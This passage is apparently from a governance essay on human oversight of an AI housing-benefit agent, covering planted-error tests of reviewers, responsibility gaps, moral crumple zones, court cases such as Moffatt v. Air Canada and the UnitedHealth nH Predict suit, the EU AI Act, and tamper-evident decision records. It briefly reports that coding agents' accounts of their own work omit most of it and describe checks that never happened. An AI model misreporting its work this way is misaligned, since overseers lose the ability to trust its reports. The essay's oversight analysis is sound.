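An office can measure its catch rate directly by planting errors. The benefit software puts an invented claim with a known fault, such as a child left off the form, into the caseworker's queue and cancels it before a letter or payment goes out. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A caseworker who still catches 80 per cent of errors should find about 16 of 20 planted ones, while one who has slipped to 20 per cent should find about four. Twenty planted errors are therefore enough to reveal a large drop but not a small one, since a result of 10 out of 20 is consistent with any true rate from about 30 to 70 per cent.

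The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If an office always plants the same error, such as a missing child, it will learn only whether people notice that error. Staff also need to know that the practice exists and that managers will use the results to adjust workloads, not to discipline individuals. Otherwise, they will warn each other about the planted errors.

Random sampling finds errors that nobody thought of planting. A colleague decides a few claims again from the file, without seeing the first decision, and the office compares the answers. This is the best way to discover a mistaken rule that the agent and the caseworker share. But wrong decisions are rare, so sampling detects drift slowly. To have a four in five chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1.6 per cent from the original 1 per cent, the office would need to recheck about 2,500 claims, which would take a working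 year at ten a day.

Making permissions expire gives someone the job of assessing the shortcuts' combined effect. The right to approve in batches, the "don't ask again" rules and the agent's newer connections would all lapse every six months unless the head of benefits renewed them. She should see the latest catch rate and sample results first, so that renewal doesn't become another routine click. She should also get a single request covering all the shortcuts. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may reject plans partly as a matter of taste, but they seem to look harder at a few large questions than at many small ones. The office also has to send reminders well ahead, so that tenants don't miss a payment because a permission lapsed during the holidays.

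Review time is the easiest thing to check, since the software can log when the caseworker opens and closes each claim. The office can also tell in advance when there won't be enough time. If careful review takes four minutes per claim, 400 claims need 1,600 minutes, but the office's one caseworker has only 400 minutes that day. A very short review time proves that no real review took place, but a long one may only mean that she left the claim open while doing something else. A compulsory minimum would only teach people to wait. Review time is more useful as a warning sign. If the typical review falls from four minutes to two, the office can plant more errors that month to find out whether the caseworker has become quicker or has stopped reading.

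## Who answers for an approved decision

Even an office that tests its reviewers will approve some wrong decisions. Suppose Mr Brandt, who uses a wheelchair, rents a flat with a second bedroom for his night carer. The rent is over the city's limit for one person, but the rules allow a higher limit for medical need, which a doctor's letter in his file confirms. The housing agent leaves the letter out of its summary and proposes a refusal. Its summaries used to list every document in the file, but the supplier recently changed them to cover only the five that the agent ranks as most relevant. The caseworker approves the refusal after 90 seconds, because her manager has set a quota of 266 claims a day and she has 400 minutes to review them. Mr Brandt borrows €1,500 towards his rent over the next five months, until a debt adviser finds the mistake.

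A tenant who asks who is accountable may want an explanation, someone to blame, his money, or a correction that protects him and other tenants from the same mistake.

### Reasons, blame, compensation and repair

The caseworker can explain to Mr Brandt that his rent was over the limit, but not why the doctor's letter made no difference, because nobody weighed it. If the office asks the agent, the agent will write a new explanation that may not match what it did at the time. A true explanation has to mention the summary format and the quota, so only the office as a whole can give it, and only if it kept records.

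Blame is for people who acted badly. The caseworker, her manager, someone at the supplier and whoever accepted the new format are all candidates.

Compensation requires money and a legal duty to pay, but not necessarily someone at fault. The city owes Mr Brandt his benefit even if everybody took reasonable care. It may then recover some of its costs from the supplier, depending on the contract.

Fixing the fault requires power over the workflow. The caseworker may be able to reopen this claim, but she can't lower her own quota or change the summary. Somebody also has to search the refusals made since the update for other cases where the agent left out a medical letter.

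An office can do any of these without the others. It could pay Mr Brandt but keep the new format, or discipline the caseworker but never explain the refusal. If it tells him only that a caseworker approved the decision, it gives him someone to blame but doesn't explain the refusal, pay him or change the format.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly bear responsibility. For an approved decision, the argument runs as follows:

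1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The reviewer lacked knowledge, control or both.
3. The designers did not foresee the case, because the agent's behaviour comes from training and not from rules they wrote.
4. Nobody else is a candidate for blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

The claim about the reviewer is plausible here because Mr Brandt's caseworker didn't know about the letter and couldn't have read the file in 90 seconds. The claim would be false if the screen had listed the letter as uncited and she'd had time to open it.

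The claim about the designers depends on whether they had to foresee this particular error or only the risk of such errors. Probably nobody at the supplier foresaw that the agent would rank a doctor's letter sixth, but anyone could foresee that a summary of five documents from a file of nine would sometimes omit an important one. The first premise has the same ambiguity. Most people would blame a driver who speeds past a school and hits a child he never saw, because he knew the risk and chose to speed. He would deserve no blame if blame required knowledge of the particular harm.

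The main reply to Matthias is that the fourth premise is false. People decided what the agent could read, what it could execute, which questions it could settle and how long a review could take. They controlled these conditions, though not each output. *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, therefore argues that an organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review should take on legal duties because of that choice. It adds that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop the harm. Mr Brandt's caseworker had the authority but lacked the information and the time.

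Matthias could answer that controlling the conditions an agent works under is still not controlling its behaviour. An office might set every grant sensibly, test the agent and give reviewers plenty of time, and still miss an error that nobody could reasonably have expected. Nobody would deserve blame for that error. But nobody deserves blame when a patient at a well-run hospital has an unprecedented reaction to a drug, and the hospital may still owe the patient an explanation and money. The gap is therefore real but limited to blame, and an office can't claim that it exists until somebody has checked whether anyone who set the conditions was at fault.

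### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different problem, in which the wrong person takes the blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

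One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless went to the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made real mistakes, but because of automation they had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over during the hardest part of the flight.

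Elish and Matthias can both be right, since he writes about who deserves blame and she writes about who gets it. When nobody obviously deserves blame, it is convenient to blame the person whose name is on the approval. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware describes this happening in offices, where employees with long queues and little explanation click through and then get blamed. Elish's evidence is a set of accident histories chosen to illustrate the idea, so it can't show how common the problem is.

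In Mr Brandt's case, an ordinary approval log would contain the caseworker's name and the time, but not the quota or the change of format. An inquiry that relied on the log alone would blame only the caseworker. How much blame she deserves depends on facts outside the log. She deserves a good deal if she knew that the new summaries left out documents and told no one, but almost none if she had warned her manager twice that 90 seconds was too short.

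The manager has more to answer for if he knew that a careful review takes four minutes. The supplier's share of the blame depends on whether it announced the new format. If it did, anyone in the office who accepted the update without testing it on old claims is also to blame. There is probably no responsibility gap here, but the caseworker becomes a moral crumple zone if the office disciplines no one else.

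### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts have found it easier to decide who owes compensation than philosophers have found it to decide who is to blame. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page on the site excluded claims made after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

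In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

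The tribunal did not need to identify an employee who had behaved badly to hold the company responsible. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't have to consider whether human approval changes anything, because nobody had approved the chatbot's answer. Approval shouldn't change the company's responsibility to the customer. If a company answers for a statement that nobody checked, it should also answer for one that someone checked in a hurry.

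### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

A pending American case is closer to Mr Brandt's. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying for rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. A tool called nH Predict compares each patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that the insurer used it in place of doctors to deny care.

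UnitedHealth denies this. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the tool is a guide for providers and families and that coverage decisions are based on official criteria and the member's plan. As in the SCHUFA case, the dispute is whether an output that a company calls preparatory was really the decision.

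The court has not ruled on that. It dismissed several claims but let two proceed: breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Those two survived because the insurer had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An institution that states who will make its decisions may therefore have to prove later that those people made them.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The company must also produce records on the pay, evaluation and discipline of the staff who recommend care, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board. It may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines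 behind the tool.

That seems a sensible place to draw the line. According to the newsletter, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the tool's projection, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, an inquiry could learn more from the target than from the code, because employees can't treat a forecast as just a guide when they can lose their jobs for departing from it.

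Reports of the case often mention a "90 per cent error rate". The plaintiffs base that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and they allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. For 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals, 180 reversals and 99,800 denials that nobody appealed. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent, but a reversal rate that high is still a good reason to examine the denials that were not appealed.

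Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, by which time Lokken's family will have waited more than five years. Those dates may have changed because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), from September, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies any liability and argues that certification would be inappropriate. Cigna faces a similar suit, and Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that the patients asked on 30 October for a class of three million members.

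### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple arithmetic rather than AI. The government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme counted that amount even in the 13 fortnights when she had truthfully reported no income. The government could then conclude that she had been overpaid for six months.

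Officials used to investigate such mismatches by hand. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with years-old payslips. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

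This time, blame reached ministers and senior officials. The commission questioned them, criticised several by name and referred some people for further investigation in a sealed chapter. Front-line staff had raised concerns while the scheme was running. In 2024 a separate investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct. But establishing who had known what required an inquiry with the power to compel documents and testimony, and most wrongly decided benefit claims will never receive that kind of inquiry.

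### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses the system. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

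Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, which probably covers the housing agent. Its supplier probably couldn't claim an exemption by arguing that the agent only prepares the assessment. The Act exempts some preparatory systems, but never those that profile people, and an agent that evaluates a tenant's finances very likely profiles the tenant.

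These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them days before they were due to start. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations of providers and deployers will apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems such as the housing agent, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates that don't depend on when the technical standards are ready. A system in use before its date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Older systems for public authorities have a separate deadline, which the original Act set at August 2030.

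Organisations that use AI already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amending law softened this duty but kept the requirement that people who oversee high-risk systems be competent.

For Mr Brandt, the most important word in Article 26 is "support". A city could train the caseworker well and give her full authority to refuse the agent's proposal, but still leave her only 90 seconds to review it. The Act doesn't set a minimum time, so regulators or courts will have to decide whether support includes enough time to read the file, as it surely should. Article 14 may also concern the supplier, because a summary that drops documents without notice makes the agent's output harder to interpret. But a breach of either article wouldn't by itself get Mr Brandt his €1,500.

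### What the record must hold

Keeping logs for six months is too short for a later inquiry. Mr Brandt's adviser found the mistake after five months, and the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to January 2017. An office should keep the record of a decision at least until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed.

Darapaneni and colleagues call the chain an auditor needs "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation, decision and action to the action's effect, with an entry for every handoff between agents. For an approved decision, the chain must also cover the reviewer's working conditions.

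| What the record holds | Who or what writes it | What it settles in Mr Brandt's case |
|---|---|---|
| Every document in the file, which ones the agent opened and which ones it cited | Benefit software and the log of tool calls | Whether the agent missed the letter or read it and left it out |
| The approval request exactly as it appeared, with the version of the summary format | Software behind the approval screen | Whether the caseworker could have known about the letter |
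| When she opened the request and each document, and when she decided | Benefit software | Whether she had time to look, and whether she did |
| The letter or payment that went out | The gate that executed the call | Whether the office did what she approved |
| Who set each permission, the quota and the format, and when | A register that each of them signs | Who controlled the conditions |

The record can show what the agent left out only if it starts from a complete list of the documents in the file. The office can then compare that list with the documents the agent opened and the ones it included in the summary. If the agent never opened the doctor's letter, the office should check the agent's access and its search. If the agent opened the letter but omitted it, the fault lies in the summary. The list has to come from the benefit software, because an agent can't report omitting a letter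 it never opened.

That is one reason the agent should not be the record's only author. Another is that coding agents' reports of their own work leave out most of it and sometimes describe checks that never took place. Likewise, a caseworker facing discipline shouldn't be able to edit her own review times, and Leeson shouldn't have kept the books at Barings.

The agent's account of its reasons is still worth keeping, labeled as the agent's account, and so is a human's. An investigator can compare both with the events that other software recorded.

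A detailed record also creates a privacy problem. If it copies every document, anyone who can read it can learn about Ms Keller's stay in the refuge. It is safer for the record to point to protected copies of the documents, and for the office to require separate permission to read the record.

### A record built during the work

Seck (2026) argues in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* that a system should produce its record as it works instead of assembling it from logs afterwards. Seck's design, Cognitive Core, divides a decision into nine kinds of step, such as retrieving evidence, checking it against rules, challenging a conclusion and deciding how much human review the case needs. Each step must produce output in a set form. When the system chooses its own next step, it records the choice and the reason before that step runs.

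A chain of codes makes later changes detectable. If *c*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, its code is

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *c*ᵢ),

where SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a short code and ∥ means joining the two texts together. If somebody alters the fifth entry, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Someone who controls the whole record could recompute them all, so an office should also lodge the latest code with an outside body. The chain protects the text from tampering but can't establish that the text was true when the system wrote it.

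Seck tested Cognitive Core on 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to approve medical treatment. For comparison, Seck ran the same cases through two simpler set-ups: a single long prompt, and a pair of prompts that plan and then decide. The paper's headline figures are 10 correct decisions for Cognitive Core, six for the single prompt and five for the pair. Its case-by-case table shows one fewer for each, so the scores should be nine, five and four.

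Seck cares more about which errors would have taken effect without human review. Cognitive Core stopped both its wrong decisions for review, while the simpler set-ups flagged none of theirs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cognitive Core stopped seven of the 11 cases. If it had picked seven at random, it would have caught both errors 38 per cent of the time. The paper also describes no way for the simpler set-ups to request a review, so they could hardly have done better on this measure.

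The cases came from one field, and Seck chose them to expose the weaknesses that the design addresses. Nine out of 11 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 48 to 98 per cent, and Seck agrees that the sample is too small to be confident in the accuracy figures. The system was also slow, taking five to 11 minutes on the five cases with published times, while the simpler set-ups took less than a minute and a half.

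One of the errors shows why such a record is useful. A patient had asked for surgery at two levels of the neck, but only one level met the criteria. Cognitive Core first reached the correct answer, which was to approve one level. Its challenge step then flagged that answer as faulty, and the system changed it to approve both. An investigator who saw only the final decision would conclude that the system had misread the criteria. With the full record, she would find that the system had the correct answer and changed it after the challenge step, which needs a different fix. Seck tested the decisions but not the record, so it is unknown whether the record would help investigators find faults faster or more accurately.

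### Does dividing the powers divide the responsibility?

One objection to separating the agent's knowledge (K), action (A) and decision (D) grants is that, if they have different owners, nobody is responsible for the outcome even when everyone has done their job. Each owner may answer a complaint by showing that their own grant was in order. In Mr Brandt's case all three would be right, because the agent had access to the doctor's letter, the refusal went out only after approval, and the agent settled nothing itself.

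Part of the objection wrongly treats blame as a fixed amount to be divided. If two managers each ignore the same warning, the second manager's neglect doesn't halve the first's blame. Compensation doesn't have to follow the internal division of responsibility either. Mr Brandt has a claim against the city, and he shouldn't have to work out which official caused his loss. Leaving all the powers with one person also doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer for their use in time, as the collapse of Barings showed.

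The objection is right about repair. The summary format and the quota caused the harm, and neither belongs to K, A or D. Artzt and deVadoss observe that harm from such systems usually comes from how the parts interact and rarely from one defective part. Three owners, each responsible for one grant, can all miss such a problem, and none of them could fix it alone.

### A name for each grant

A popular remedy is to give every AI workflow a named human owner. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says in ITPro, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The owner must be able to change or suspend the workflow. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* similarly argues that before American government agencies deploy a system, they should designate officials with the power to suspend it. Both articles offer opinions but no evidence that named owners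 reduce errors.

The proposal still suits the housing office, with one owner for each grant and another for the whole workflow. The workflow's owner would sign off on the format of the approval request and the number of claims per caseworker. She would have had to accept the supplier's update before it took effect, and could have tested it on 50 old claims first. She would also have had the figures showing that the quota left too little time for careful review. Under Wilczek's principle that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake", questions about Mr Brandt's refusal would go to the workflow's owner before the caseworker.

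A named owner can also become a crumple zone. If the city makes one official the owner of 60 workflows, and each needs three hours of attention a month, she needs 180 hours, which is more than a full-time job. Her signature would then mean as little as a caseworker's after a 90-second review. Owners need the same information, authority and time that Artzt and deVadoss require for reviewers. The office can check whether she has them by asking whether she sees complaints and test results, whether she could stop the agent this afternoon without anyone's permission, and how many other systems she owns. If the city's finance director imposes the quota over her objection, the finance director should sign for the quota.

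Ownership of the workflow should belong to a post, with a dated handover, because people often change jobs before a lawsuit ends. The owner should have to give Mr Brandt a full explanation within a few weeks, get his claim reopened, and find the other tenants whose letters the agent left out. She should not have to accept the blame in advance, because that would give her a reason to hide the record of what went wrong.
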